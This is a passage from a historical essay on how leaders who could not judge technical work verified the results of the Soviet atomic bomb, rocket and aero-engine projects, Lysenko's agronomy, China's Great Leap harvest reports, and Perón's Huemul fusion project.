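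The physical evidence was far stronger. To fake the result with ordinary explosives, Kurchatov would have had to bring thousands of tons of them to a site full of soldiers and security men. The Americans soon collected radioactive debris and identified it as coming from a plutonium bomb. The chemist Albert Ghiorso even worked out from rainwater samples that the Soviet production reactor had been running for about a year. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, which gave the Soviet leaders confirmation from a rival government that had no reason to flatter Kurchatov.

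The bomb thus met three of the four conditions well. Stalin had fixed the goal in advance, a layman could see the result, and the project's staff couldn't control what the Americans detected in rainwater. It met the fourth condition, timing, less well because nobody could be sure that the bomb would work until the money had been spent. Still, Stalin would have learned of a failure soon enough to order another attempt.

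### Rewards and threats

In the best-known story about the project, Beria kept a list of participants grouped by importance. If the bomb worked, the top group would become Heroes of Socialist Labour and the second would receive the Order of Lenin. If it failed, he would have the top group shot and the second imprisoned for 25 years. Khariton and Smirnov attributed the story to veterans who had overheard conversations. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the story may be apocryphal but accurately reflects how the scientists felt.

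The rewards are well documented. A decree of 29 October 1949 made 33 people Heroes of Socialist Labour and gave 260 the Order of Lenin. Khariton got a million roubles, the best car in the country, a mansion and a country house. The government also guaranteed his children a place at any Soviet university if they passed the entrance examination. Shamberg, who knew some of the families, explains that this was among the most valuable rewards for Jewish scientists, because universities were turning away almost all Jewish applicants.

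Stalin could reward success generously because he knew whether the project had succeeded. The prizes also made his promises more believable, because the scientists could see in 1949 that he had kept to the terms he announced to the project in 1946.

Threats were less effective in the middle of the project, as Beria's visit to the uranium enrichment plant shows. The plant began running in 1948, but its machinery kept breaking down and it produced almost no highly enriched uranium. The managers consulted German specialists, who had never seen anything on such a scale and couldn't help. Participants recalled that Beria gave the managers three months to fix the plant and advised them to "prepare rusks", meaning get ready for prison.

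Beria could see from the plant's low output that it was failing, but he did not know why. Before leaving, he arranged for prominent chemists to examine the problem. Their proposals led to new motors and a supply of dry air, among other changes, and the plant began to produce uranium enriched to 75 per cent. The bomb needed 94 per cent, so a second plant had to finish the enrichment by a different method. Beria's threat may have made everyone work faster, but the chemists found out what was wrong.

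### Decisions that Stalin and Beria left to the scientists

Stalin and Beria could decide how much money and labour to provide, where to build, and whether to insist on the American design, but they couldn't judge how much plutonium the bomb needed, how pure the reactor's graphite had to be, or whether a chemical process would work in a factory. The designers settled the amount of plutonium by experiment in July 1948. A review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* quotes his conclusion that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". Beria kept the physicists under surveillance, but he had to let them settle questions of physics by scientific argument if he wanted a bomb.

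The test also did not measure how the scientists and workers were treated. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at the plutonium plant, recalled typical radiation doses of 100 rad a year and said that many of her colleagues died in the 1950s. She had swept plutonium oxide from the rafters without a mask or gloves. The leaders had ordered a bomb by a certain date, and nobody's prize depended on the chemists' health. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this neglect, although Stalin's government showed little concern for workers' lives on any project.

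### The rocket

The Soviet long-range rocket programme also began with a foreign design. Engineers led by Sergei Korolev studied the German V-2, fired captured examples in 1947 and flew their own copy, the R-1, in 1948. Unlike the bomb's designers, they had the original weapon, so they could see how it performed before testing the copy.

Rockets are also easier to test repeatedly. Officials can set a range in advance, watch the launch and find out within minutes whether the rocket has reached the target area. Korolev's R-7, designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, failed on its first flight in May 1957. In August it flew the full distance. The Soviet government announced the flight within days, but the foreign public could not verify the claim.

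On 4 October 1957, an R-7 rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Its radio transmitter broadcast on frequencies that amateurs could receive, and people around the world heard it pass overhead. So Nikita Khrushchev, who by then led the Soviet Union, did not have to trust Korolev's instruments to verify that the launch had succeeded.

However, Khrushchev could not learn everything he wanted to know from Sputnik. The dummy warhead on the August flight had broken up on its way down, and a satellite that stayed in orbit couldn't show whether the engineers had fixed this. An impressive public success can make a layman overestimate how much of a project works. Khrushchev still needed engineers to choose the engines and fuel and to explain the failures.

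### The Manhattan Project

In *Rockets for Regimes*, Erickson and Petersen (2020) compare missile programmes in Nazi Germany and Maoist China and argue that authoritarian states can create good conditions for such projects. Both regimes gathered talented people in privileged, closed communities, where career success became tied to the regime's success.

The United States built the first atomic bomb in much the same way as the Soviet Union built its own. The Manhattan Project was a centrally directed programme under an army general, Leslie Groves, with unlimited priority and a closed town at Los Alamos. Like the Soviet leaders, the American leaders couldn't judge nuclear physics, but they didn't threaten to shoot their physicists. Reed and Kramish calculate that the Americans took 31 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first test, and the Soviets took 32.

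The similar times don't show that the two systems were equally efficient, because the Soviets had a stolen design and the Americans had far more specialists. Chernyshev counts about 140 Soviet physicists working on nuclear questions at the end of 1945, compared with 1,200 specialists brought into the American project. The comparison does show that neither terror nor a design to copy was necessary. This matters because copying is an obvious rival explanation for the Soviet success.

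Money and priority are harder to rule out as explanations, since both governments spent enormously. Chernyshev attributes the Soviet achievement to a vital national task, specialists united in making a single product, and powerful government support. His account is openly patriotic, but those factors surely helped. We can't tell from two successful bombs whether the same support would have produced good results in a field where leaders had no such visible test. The Soviet Union's earlier aero-engine projects are a better comparison, because officials had to choose between engines long before anyone could fly them.

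## What did Soviet officials do with engine projects they could not judge?

By the early 1930s the piston engine and propeller were nearing their limits. Propellers lose efficiency as they spin faster, so a propeller aircraft could never approach the speed of sound or fly in the stratosphere. Designers in several countries were looking for a new kind of engine, and Soviet officials had to decide which of their designers to pay. In *The Market for Inventions*, the economic historian Mark Harrison describes four rival camps. He worked from plans and reports that officials wrote before anyone knew which engines would succeed.

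One camp wanted rocket aircraft. A rocket carries its own oxygen, so it works at any altitude, but it burns fuel so fast that powered flight lasts only a few minutes. The jet designers wanted an engine that draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it, which required better heat-resistant alloys than anyone had. The steam engineers proposed an oil-fired boiler whose steam would spin a turbine to turn the propeller. The idea was plausible because ships and power stations already ran on steam turbines. The fourth camp thought the other proposals were unrealistic and kept improving piston engines.

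The engineers who favored piston engines were right until 1945, because none of the new engines contributed anything practical to the Soviet war effort. After that, jets became the dominant aircraft engines. Rockets were poor engines for aircraft but a good way to deliver atomic bombs, which nobody had invented when the rocket designers started. Steam aircraft engines never became practical. Officials in 1932 did not know any of this, or whether and when a war would come.

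Better experts might not have helped Soviet officials, because in the 1930s even experts could not judge the future of the jet engine. In June 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences announced that the turbojet was technically infeasible, as Harrison recounts in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004). A German turbojet aircraft had flown in secret the year before.

Stalin seems to have understood how hard it was to judge a design early. The aircraft designer Alexander Yakovlev recalled him saying that a poem shows its author's talent at once, but a design can look attractive on paper and fail much later, after a large team has spent a great deal on it.

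Harrison counts roughly 30 major projects to develop new kinds of engine between 1932 and 1946, of which 7 were for rockets, 10 for steam turbines and 13 for jets. Only two of the jet projects produced workable engines in that time: Arkhip Lyulka's turbojet and Vladimir Uvarov's turboprop, in which a gas turbine turns a propeller.

Until 1939 more effort went into steam than into either of the other new engines. Harrison measures effort in project-years, one for each year that a major project ran. In this account, steam had used 16 project-years when the authorities abandoned it in 1939. But *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (Harrison 2003) gives a total of 34, which is probably right because the yearly figures in that article add up to it. By the end of 1937 steam had cost about 20 million rubles. That was only about 3 per cent of the planned military research budget,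 but the Soviet Union was possibly spending as much on steam aircraft as the rest of the world combined.

### Designers in search of a patron

Stalin couldn't order the engine he needed because he didn't know which one it was, so designers brought their proposals to officials. The Red Army paid for most of the research and industrial ministries ran most of the laboratories, so a designer needed a backer in one or the other. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who ran the army's weapons programme until 1936, backed the rocket engineers. Mikhail Kaganovich, who was in charge of the aircraft industry, backed the steam engineers. In 1936, Kaganovich described how one steam project had begun three years earlier. A designer named Tsvetkov proposed a turbine to him, Kaganovich went to his boss, and the boss signed a decree.

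Lyulka was right about jets and had a much harder time. His work began in 1936 with a steam project in Kharkov, which soon convinced him that steam had no future in aviation. He needed three years, a night-time meeting with Kaganovich and a letter to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to get proper funding. Within days of the German invasion in 1941, officials shelved his engine in favour of a rocket fighter, a project that ended in catastrophe in early 1943.

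Designers who failed to get permission sometimes started anyway. They diverted money and equipment from other work, then used the first results to ask for official backing. Harrison illustrates this with a Russian joke in which the physicist Abram Ioffe hides an atomic research project from party inspectors behind a door marked "Stockroom". The habit spread staff too thinly. In May 1942, when the war had made everything scarce, the director of the main rocket institute complained that one department had 26 research topics for 10 engineers.

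Designers also used the foreign press to argue for funding. They asked for money to catch up when journals reported progress abroad, but they also asked for it when the journals went quiet, claiming that foreigners must be working in secret. Because the request was the same in both cases, officials could learn nothing about the engine from it.

### Many projects and small instalments

One substitute officials had for judgement was to give a little money to many projects. If each project has one chance in ten of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, 13 projects have about a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The steam projects gave much less protection than the same number of independent projects would have, because they shared the same flaw. A typical steam design weighed about 1 kilogram per horsepower, while the best piston engines of the late 1930s weighed between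 0.6 and 0.7. A heavy bomber with a boiler in its fuselage and condensers in its wings would have had little room for fuel, crew or bombs.

This policy also requires someone who can recognise a success. Officials could recognise a successful aircraft engine once it was built, even though they couldn't have predicted which project would produce it.

Officials who could not judge a project could also pay for it in instalments. At the start, an official might know only that an engineer was enthusiastic and had some qualifications and a few letters of recommendation. By paying for a year at a time and asking for reports, he could find out more before he spent more. If the reports showed that two of three similar teams had built something and the third had not, he had reason to doubt the third, even if he understood none of their work. But comparing steam engineers with each other couldn't show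 him whether a steam engine would ever power an aircraft.

Officials sometimes asked rival designers, who knew more than they did and were often willing to criticise each other. Late in 1937 the defence industry asked Uvarov, who was working on gas turbines, to assess a project that combined gas and steam. He advised stopping it because it duplicated existing work on gas and steam turbines. He may have been right, but stopping it would also have reduced competition for his own work. When Molotov received a proposal to concentrate jet research in a small army bureau called KB-7, the ministry asked the head of the main rocket institute for his opinion, and he proposed concentrating it in his own institute instead.

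Competition also gave designers a reason to hide their work. For a year, an engineer at a Leningrad factory couldn't get a pass to see a steam turbine that the factory was building. A colleague explained that each designer wanted the invention to carry his own name.

Another drawback of small instalments was that officials always paid less than a designer had asked for, so he could blame any failure on lack of money. He could also blame the factory that made the parts. With the archives and more than sixty years of hindsight, Harrison can say that steam was a bad idea for aircraft, but he doesn't try to say which steam projects also suffered from poor funding or leadership.

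### Why officials kept paying

A funder can find out that a project is bad and still have good reason to continue it. Harrison gives the example of a project that is expected to cost 100,000 rubles a year for two years and would be worth 1 million if it succeeded. The official puts the chance of success at 25 per cent, so he values the project at 250,000 rubles, 50,000 more than its expected cost, and approves it. If he had known it would take three years, he would have expected to lose 50,000 and turned it down.

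Two years later he has spent the 200,000 rubles and has nothing to show for it. The designers ask for one more year. The official is now more sceptical and puts the chance of success at 20 per cent, which makes the project worth 200,000. But he can't recover the money he has already spent, so he only has to compare the 200,000 with the 100,000 that another year would cost. He expects to gain 100,000 rubles by continuing, twice what he expected at the start, so he pays for another year even though the project should never have begun.

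The same reasoning applies the year after. If the designers always need one more year, the official should keep paying until he thinks their chance of success is below 10 per cent. A designer who foresees this has a reason to promise an engine in two years even if he knows it will take three.

Qian and Xu, in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, call research "too-early-to know" at the outset and "too-late-to stop" afterwards. Harrison took the reasoning in his example from Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and each period costs one unit of capital. The lender can't tell good projects from poor ones until he has spent the first unit.

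Suppose a poor project costs two units, paid one at a time, and when finished brings in 1.2 units after the cost of supervising it. The lender loses 0.8 on the whole project, but once he has paid the first unit, he gains 0.2 by paying the second. People with poor projects know that he will pay, so they apply. They would stay away if they expected him to stop halfway, because in the model an abandoned project leaves them worse off than if they had never started. The lender would like to threaten to stop, but they would not believe him because they know he gains by finishing.

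Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the capital among several lenders can make the threat believable. The first lender then needs someone else to pay for the second period and has to share the proceeds, so he supervises less. If this reduces what a poor project brings in from 1.2 to 0.9, nobody will finish it, and people with poor projects stop applying. But lenders also become reluctant to fund good projects that pay off slowly, such as a new aircraft engine.

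Soviet designers had several possible funders, including the army, the civil aviation authority and the electricity industry, but this did little to discipline them. A designer refused at one level appealed to the next. In early 1939 the army and navy withdrew 47.5 million rubles of the 77.5 million they had agreed to spend on research in the ammunition industry. The main rocket institute still did almost twice as much work, in rubles, that year as the year before. Harrison suggests that its ministry got some of the cuts reversed, or made up the difference from its own budget.

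For most projects, Harrison rejects the political explanation that officials behaved this way to buy the designers' loyalty. If that had been their aim, they wouldn't have minded much whether the engines worked, and they minded a great deal. At a review of the steam projects in August 1936, Kaganovich told the engineers that they could put a railway locomotive in an aircraft, but the aircraft would weigh 2,000 tons. "I can't sit for three years and see no results," he said.

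At the same meeting Kaganovich offered one designer a heavy bomber for a test. He would pay whatever it cost, and the designer could smash the bomber to pieces as long as he got it 100 metres off the ground under steam power. This was a good test for a layman to set, because anyone could see the result and no report could substitute for it. But nobody could run the test until somebody had built an engine to put in the bomber. Two steam projects were still running at the end of 1936, and the authorities let four more start in 1937. By the end of that year, engineers had tried and failed to fit a steam turbine into a bomber of the same type.

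### How projects ended

Officials had no clear rule for deciding when a project had failed. Harrison finds that they renewed funding each year until they suddenly lost patience, then stopped it and often punished people. They cancelled five of the six remaining steam projects in 1938 and the last by the end of 1939. This was fairly quick by Western standards. Two American companies and one British one were still working on steam aircraft in about 1943, so dictatorships were clearly not alone in continuing too long with a bad engine.

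The rocket engineers fared worse. The secret police arrested their patron Tukhachevsky in May 1937, and he died soon after. In October they began arresting the staff of the main rocket institute, including its director and the engine designer Valentin Glushko. In June 1938 the authorities suspended work on a rocket aircraft that Glushko had been designing with Sergei Korolev, because they wanted weapons they could use soon. A few days later they arrested Korolev, and he was sentenced to ten years' forced labour as a Trotskyist saboteur. His aircraft first flew in 1940, while he was still a prisoner, and other people took the credit.

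KB-7, the army's rocket bureau, lasted a little longer. According to its entry in the annual report for 1938, it had supplied no weapons "in view of the long-term character of work". That may have been a fair description of rocket research, but an idle bureau could have given the same explanation. KB-7 lost all its funding in the cuts of early 1939. The staff began denouncing each other, and the police arrested the director.

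Dewatripont and Maskin observe in a footnote that a funder's threat of jail may not be believable if he needs the same people to finish the project. The Soviet secret police avoided this problem by running design bureaus inside prisons. Korolev eventually worked in one, at an engine factory in Kazan. The threat was more believable because the state could imprison a designer and still keep most of the benefit of his skill.

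### Did terror keep out weak designers?

Harrison concludes that, in the system as a whole, "chaos did not frustrate intentions." Designers pestered officials, rewards had little to do with results, and officials changed the criteria for punishment without warning. Yet the system produced a stream of excellent designs that kept the Red Army close to the world's technical frontier.

He suggests that arbitrary punishment may have helped. Adverse selection would normally fill such a field with people who had no talent but wanted a comfortable job. Terror made the job dangerous for everyone, but it may have deterred cautious people with weak ideas more than those who cared only about aircraft and rockets. Suppose the risk of arrest makes the job worth 10 units less to every designer. A designer who would otherwise value it 3 units more than his next best job will leave, while one who would value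 it 20 units more will stay.

Harrison offers this as a possibility, and the evidence for it is mixed. Such a filter selects for devotion, but devoted engineers can still be wrong, and there is no sign that the steam engineers were less devoted than Lyulka. Even in 1937, in the middle of the terror, members of the public were sending the army their own designs for engines and aircraft. One proposed to lighten his aircraft by filling the wings with hydrogen, which would have helped little because a cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only about a kilogram.

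The punishments didn't follow results either. The authorities shot Georgy Langemak, an engineer at the rocket institute who had developed the rocket mortar that became famous in the war as the Katyusha. Korolev and Glushko later built the Soviet Union's great post-war rockets. Only one of the steam engineers is known to have gone to a camp, on a charge of espionage rather than wasting money. Another, who had asked for 10 million rubles more in December 1937, later became a leader of the uranium industry. The records are incomplete, but they suggest that a designer's connections mattered more than whether his engine was any good.

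Harrison's other explanation for why able designers kept working is that they wanted the credit for being first. Colleagues awarded that credit, so the state couldn't easily give it or take it away. He points out that the government began offering enormous prizes once foreigners had clearly won the race to build a jet. In 1948 Lyulka received 600,000 rubles, about a hundred times his monthly pay of two years earlier. The government may also have begun offering these prizes because officials now knew what a working jet engine looked like, so they could promise a fortune for one without much risk of paying for a failure.

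### Foreign engines settle the question

Stalin's war cabinet gave new attention to jet propulsion in February 1944, before Germany sent jet fighters into combat and fired rockets at London later that year. By 1945 Lyulka had an engine ready for ground tests, which put him roughly where the British inventor Frank Whittle had been in 1939. The delay was long, but Harrison estimates that Soviet research on jets and rockets for aircraft had cost no more than about $10 million. The German V-2 rocket cost about $2 billion.

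At the end of the war Soviet forces seized jet engines and rockets in Germany, and in 1946 the British government approved the sale of 25 Rolls-Royce Nene engines, followed by 30 of another model. Soviet officials could now put a foreign engine on a test stand and tell their designers to match it, so they no longer had to decide which camp to believe. The MiG-15, the first Soviet jet fighter to go into mass production, used the Nene.

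Officials also changed how they managed research. At a meeting in March 1946, the aircraft ministry told designers that it would no longer spend money on a project only to find out that the money had been wasted. By 1947 its plan listed 48 engine projects, each backed by a government decree, with technical targets and a date for handing the engine over to outside assessors. Officials had thus set the test in advance and assigned it to people other than the designers, which they could hardly have done in 1932.

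The earlier years of work had some value. Harrison argues that Soviet engineers could hardly have copied and improved the foreign engines so quickly without their own years of experiments. Lyulka's turbojet was also fitted to an aircraft in 1947, so Soviet designers had solved the problem themselves, though late.

### What the engines do to the strong claim

The officials who funded Lyulka's engine had no idea whether he was right, but they could verify the result by seeing whether the engine could lift an aircraft. They couldn't judge which projects to choose, but they got two workable engines by funding many projects and waiting. Lyulka's engine is therefore not a counterexample to the strong claim about verification, as long as that claim doesn't also require superiors to judge the work along the way.

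The case is also a weak test of command. Designers chose most of the goals and officials mainly reacted, so something more like a market deserves part of the credit. When officials did take control after 1944, they could use foreign engines as a guide.

We learn more about what a superior needs from the steam turbine. Kaganovich was ignorant, impatient and willing to pay, yet he got rid of a bad idea within about three years of losing his temper with it. He could do this because the engineers had to get a bomber off the ground and failed. Without such a test, they could have kept asking for another year, and on Harrison's figures an official would have been right to keep paying if he still gave them a better than 10 per cent chance of success.

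## Why did Lysenko's false claims last decades and Perón's fusion project only a few years?

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko began making false claims about crops in the late 1920s and kept the backing of Soviet leaders until 1964, even though anyone can weigh grain. A layman should be able to judge a wheat harvest about as easily as whether a bomber can take off. In Argentina, President Juan Perón paid a physicist to produce energy by nuclear fusion, which no layman could have recognised in a laboratory. He approved the project in June 1949 and cancelled it in November 1952.

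Lysenko's claims outlasted Perón's fusion project mostly because of differences in who ran the tests and who was free to report the results. If what mattered were whether a layman could see the result, Lysenko's claims would have failed sooner than Perón's project.

### What Lysenko claimed

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will form ears. Lysenko moistened the seed, kept it cold and sowed it in spring, a treatment he called vernalization. The effect is real, and other researchers already knew about it. He falsely claimed that farms could use it to raise their yields substantially.

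He also claimed that plants given such treatments would pass the new habit on to their descendants. This revived an old idea, associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that living things pass on changes they acquire during their lives. *"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) reports that Soviet agronomists and geneticists rejected his results as contrary to everything known about genetics. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, at first supported Lysenko because the work might produce something useful for farmers. He broke with him in the mid-1930s, when Lysenko began to push his views on heredity.

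Joseph Stalin could not judge a dispute about heredity, but he could judge whether a theory sounded Marxist. In the early 1930s Lysenko began working with Isaak Prezent, an ideologist who helped him present his ideas in Marxist terms. Stalin could also have ordered someone to compare yields, which required no opinion about heredity.

### Why the harvest did not expose him

Showing that a treatment raises crop yields requires a comparison with untreated crops. Wheat treated with cold (vernalized) may do well because the soil was good or the rain came at the right time. A fair trial would sow treated and untreated seed in the same season on similar plots, assigned at random. According to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), Lysenko relied on questionnaires filled in by farmers, not controlled experiments, when he claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15 per cent. The blog is a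 weak source for the exact figure, but questionnaires could plausibly produce one like it.

Suppose 70 farms each sow one field with treated seed and another with untreated seed, and the treatment does nothing. Fields differ anyway, so the treated field yields 20 per cent more on 35 farms and 20 per cent less on the other 35. All 35 farms with gains return the questionnaire, but only 5 of those with losses do, because the other chairmen would rather not report a failure. The average gain in the 40 replies is (35 × 20 − 5 × 20) / 40, or 15 per cent.

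Nobody in this example has lied. Real farm chairmen had stronger reasons to slant their answers, because they knew which answer Moscow wanted. The researcher in Prendergast's model leans towards his boss's opinion in the same way. Lysenko went further. Soyfer (2001) writes in a history of his career that wide use of vernalization soon showed that it did not increase yields, and that Lysenko began to falsify his results to convince the government that he was helping the country. Communist leaders still thought highly of him.

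So people on the farms had in effect tested Lysenko's claims, and the results contradicted them, but those results didn't reach the leaders in a form they would believe. *A Medley of Potpourri* describes Soviet propaganda that exaggerated his successes and left out his failures, scientists who invented supporting data to win favour, and the destruction of evidence against him.

Soviet leaders could easily measure how much land was sown with treated seed. The popular magazine article Huxley's *Revelations in Science* puts it at 2.1 million hectares in 1935, 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940. If these figures are roughly right, the area grew almost sevenfold in five years. Collective farms sowed what the authorities told them to, so this growth mostly reflected official support for Lysenko. In a market, it would have been some evidence that farmers found the method worthwhile.

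National harvest figures couldn't show whether Lysenko's methods worked either. His early claims coincided with Stalin's drive from 1928 to force individual farmers into collective farms. Soyfer writes that the authorities condemned more than ten million of the most prosperous farmers as "kulaks", a label for rich peasants. This upheaval affected harvests far more than any seed treatment could, and officials could use it to excuse a bad year. It also gave Stalin a reason to want Lysenko to be right. Gordin and colleagues say that Stalin praised him openly to support collectivisation. Lysenko was a peasant's son who promised more grain from the new farms, which made him useful to Stalin even before anyone had measured the harvests.

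The Soviet Union had people who could have run a fair trial. Vavilov had organised a large network of breeding stations and a state system for testing crop varieties. If the government had wanted to know whether vernalization worked, it could have sent treated and untreated seed to those stations and had an answer within a few seasons.

Lysenko also kept making new proposals. After vernalization he promoted planting potatoes in summer, then a wheat with branched ears, then planting trees in dense clusters, and later a way of breeding cows for richer milk. Each proposal took several seasons to check, and by the time the results were in, the leadership was hearing about the next one.

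### The 1948 session

Lysenko became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which Vavilov had once led. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of malnutrition in prison in 1943. But the authorities had not yet banned genetics. After the war Lysenko seemed to be losing influence, according to Gordin and colleagues, and some geneticists and party officials criticised him openly.

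The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Lysenko opened with a speech that condemned genetics as a "bourgeois" science. Stalin had edited the text himself and toned it down. Where the draft said that all science has a class character, he wrote a laugh in the margin and asked about mathematics. Stalin checked the argument and thought parts of it silly, but there is no sign that he checked the crop yields as carefully.

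A few speakers defended genetics during the session. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party, and several of his critics retracted their statements. The authorities then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and rewrote courses, and almost all research in genetics stopped.

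The session did harm mainly by making claims harder to check afterward. A plant breeder who found in 1949 that one of Lysenko's methods had failed would have needed colleagues to confirm the finding and a journal to publish it. But Lysenko's supporters now controlled the journals, and the breeder's colleagues had just seen what happened to critics.

### The inspection of the farm

After Stalin died in 1953, Lysenko found a second patron in Nikita Khrushchev, who took a close interest in farming and liked him personally. Gordin and colleagues say Khrushchev funded Lysenko lavishly and supported a series of disastrous agricultural programmes that Lysenko proposed. Lysenko's showpiece was an experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow, where he crossed large cows with bulls from the smaller Jersey breed, known for its rich milk. He claimed that their descendants would give rich milk generation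 after generation.

Khrushchev visited the farm and admired it. A layman could see that the crops were good and the cows healthy, but not how the same land and animals would have done without Lysenko's methods.

Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Early the next year the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to examine the records of Lysenko's farm. It found that the cows were giving richer milk but much less of it. The farm also received far more machinery, fertiliser and other supplies than ordinary farms, which explained much of its apparent success. The academy published the findings before the end of 1965. Lysenko lost his post as director of its Institute of Genetics, and genetics returned to Soviet laboratories and universities.

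The commission could discredit the farm without settling any question about heredity. An accountant could have compared the litres of milk with the supplies. Somebody could have done this ten years earlier if Khrushchev had allowed it and the inspectors had not feared the consequences.

### China's harvest reports

Chinese leaders made the same mistake on a larger scale. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply the output of farms and factories within a few years. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and some moved rice plants from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for that year, cut the figure to 250 million in 1959, and later settled on about 200 million. Meanwhile it had taken grain from the villages based on the inflated reports, which helped to cause a famine that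 killed tens of millions of people. Every village could weigh its grain, but Mao's government judged the officials who reported the weights by the totals they reported. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign, and Mao dismissed him, which discouraged others from correcting the figures.

### Richter's promise

When Perón became president of Argentina in 1946, he had few physicists to consult. *Los inicios de la física experimental en la Argentina de Perón (1946-1955)* (Hurtado and Souza, 2019) describes a memorandum written that year by Enrique Gaviola, the only Argentine physicist with much of an international reputation. Gaviola told the ministers of war and the navy that the country had fewer than 20 physicists and chemists capable of useful research, none of them yet of the first rank. The military government before Perón had also dismissed professors who signed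 a manifesto calling for democracy, and the quarrel between government and academics continued under him.

Argentina tried to recruit Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, but the British occupation authorities in Germany would not let him travel. Then in 1948 an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter arrived with a group of German engineers led by Kurt Tank, a famous aircraft designer. Richter told Perón that he could produce energy by controlled fusion for six million dollars.

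Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, and releases energy. It powers the sun. Nuclei repel each other, so they must collide at very high speed to fuse. In practice, this means heating the fuel to many millions of degrees and keeping it hot. No country had done this in a controlled way.

Perón's main evidence that Richter could achieve fusion seems to have been a recommendation from Tank, whose expertise was in aircraft. Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported in 1951 that few American physicists had heard of Richter. He had earned his doctorate in Prague in 1935 and left no trace in the scientific record afterwards, and one of his professors vaguely remembered him as a so-so student. Perón could have learned most of this by having someone write a few letters.

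Richter chose to build on Huemul, an island in a lake near the Patagonian town of Bariloche. *El Sol en la Tierra*, Losada's popular account compiled from several sources, describes a concrete cylinder 12 metres high and 12 metres across, meant to house the reactor. Once the builders had finished it, Richter wanted it demolished because he had seen a kind of pipe he preferred. Tank assured Perón that the work was going well, and the government did as Richter asked. Richter also feared sabotage, and Perón gave him armed guards, a watchtower and sole authority over the island.

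In May 1950 Perón created the National Atomic Energy Commission, mainly to supply what Richter needed. Perón headed it himself and made a friend, Colonel Enrique González, its secretary general. González wrote to Gaviola that the commission would welcome his help. In August Gaviola offered to serve as its scientific adviser, but Hurtado and Souza found no sign of a reply.

### The announcement

On 24 March 1951 Perón held a press conference with Richter beside him, and radio stations broadcast it across the country. He announced that on 16 February the pilot plant had carried out thermonuclear reactions under controlled conditions "on a technical scale". The statement in Physics Today's *End of a Project* explains in general terms that the technicians had to reach temperatures of millions of degrees, inject nuclei into the hot zone and prevent an explosion. Perón said they had done all of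 this, but he gave no measurements that a physicist elsewhere could have checked.

Argentine newspapers celebrated, while the foreign press was almost uniformly sceptical. Physicists who spoke to Time guessed from Richter's hints that he had fired particles at lithium and mistaken a small laboratory result for something he could scale up. He had bought a special photoelectric cell and was using an Argentine material, and Argentina produces lithium. The reaction was already known, and only a few in a million of the particles fired have any effect.

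Perón now had reason to look more closely. In May he put the Huemul programme under his own direction, according to Time's *Double Check*, and a leading Dutch nuclear physicist, Cornelis Bakker, secretly visited the island. Bakker was qualified to judge what he saw, but he had come to Argentina to negotiate the sale of Dutch nuclear equipment, so he had reason to stay on good terms with everybody. The project continued for another year and a half.

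### The inspections of 1952

The first doubts that mattered came from inside the government. González asked two of Argentina's senior physicists, Teófilo Isnardi and José Collo, and several other specialists to review the work, and they had serious doubts about it. González resigned after a bitter argument with Richter, and Perón replaced him with one of his own former aides, the naval aviator Pedro Iraolagoitía.

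Iraolagoitía was not a nuclear expert, but Puglisi's *Contraalmirante Pedro Eusebio Iraolagoitía* (2015) notes that he had graduated second in his class at the naval academy, where Collo and Isnardi had taught him. He went to the island and decided that Richter was trying to fool him with noisy explosions. Losada reports that he came back and told Perón that Richter was mad. Perón was still confident in public, and as late as July 1952 he promised an atomic power plant within eighteen months to two years.

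Early in September a commission of scientists and other inspectors travelled to Huemul. The government had brought back José Antonio Balseiro, a young Argentine physicist working in Manchester, to take part. Richter said he had a way of controlling the reaction, but Balseiro showed that the lithium atoms would collide with other atoms too often for any control device based on Richter's principle to work. He added that Richter had shown surprising ignorance of the subject. The commission also concluded that the apparatus came nowhere near the temperature that fusion requires.

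Another physicist, Mario Báncora, examined the evidence for a nuclear reaction. Richter passed a powerful electric arc through a chamber and let in hydrogen. A coil near the arc then produced oscillations on a screen, and a recorder connected to a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, gave a signal. Adding hydrogen made the response stronger.

The stronger signal with hydrogen, the fuel, could not show whether fusion had occurred, because an ordinary electric arc would have given it too. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had found half a century earlier that an arc in a suitable circuit produces rapid electrical oscillations, and that the oscillations become faster in hydrogen. Early radio transmitters used this effect. Báncora concluded that the oscillations could account for the signals and that their higher frequency in hydrogen explained the stronger response.

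According to passages of his report in *Even in translation, Richter's science unimpressive* (Physics Today), Báncora then repeated the experiment in his own laboratory. He had no fusion reactor, yet he got the same oscillations on the screen and the same response from a counter 1.5 metres from the arc. Báncora could therefore check for himself what Richter's readings meant, whereas Lavrenti Beria, watching a needle move at the first Soviet reactor, had only the word of Kurchatov's team for what it meant.

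Richter said that he had further results. Iraolagoitía asked him to repeat his experiments at the navy's mechanical school, which had a good power supply. In two demonstrations the specialists again found Poulsen's arc, a phenomenon described in standard textbooks. The minister of technical affairs then asked two more physicists, Richard Gans and Antonio Rodríguez, for their opinion, which they delivered on 20 October and which was also unfavourable. The government cancelled the project on 22 November 1952.

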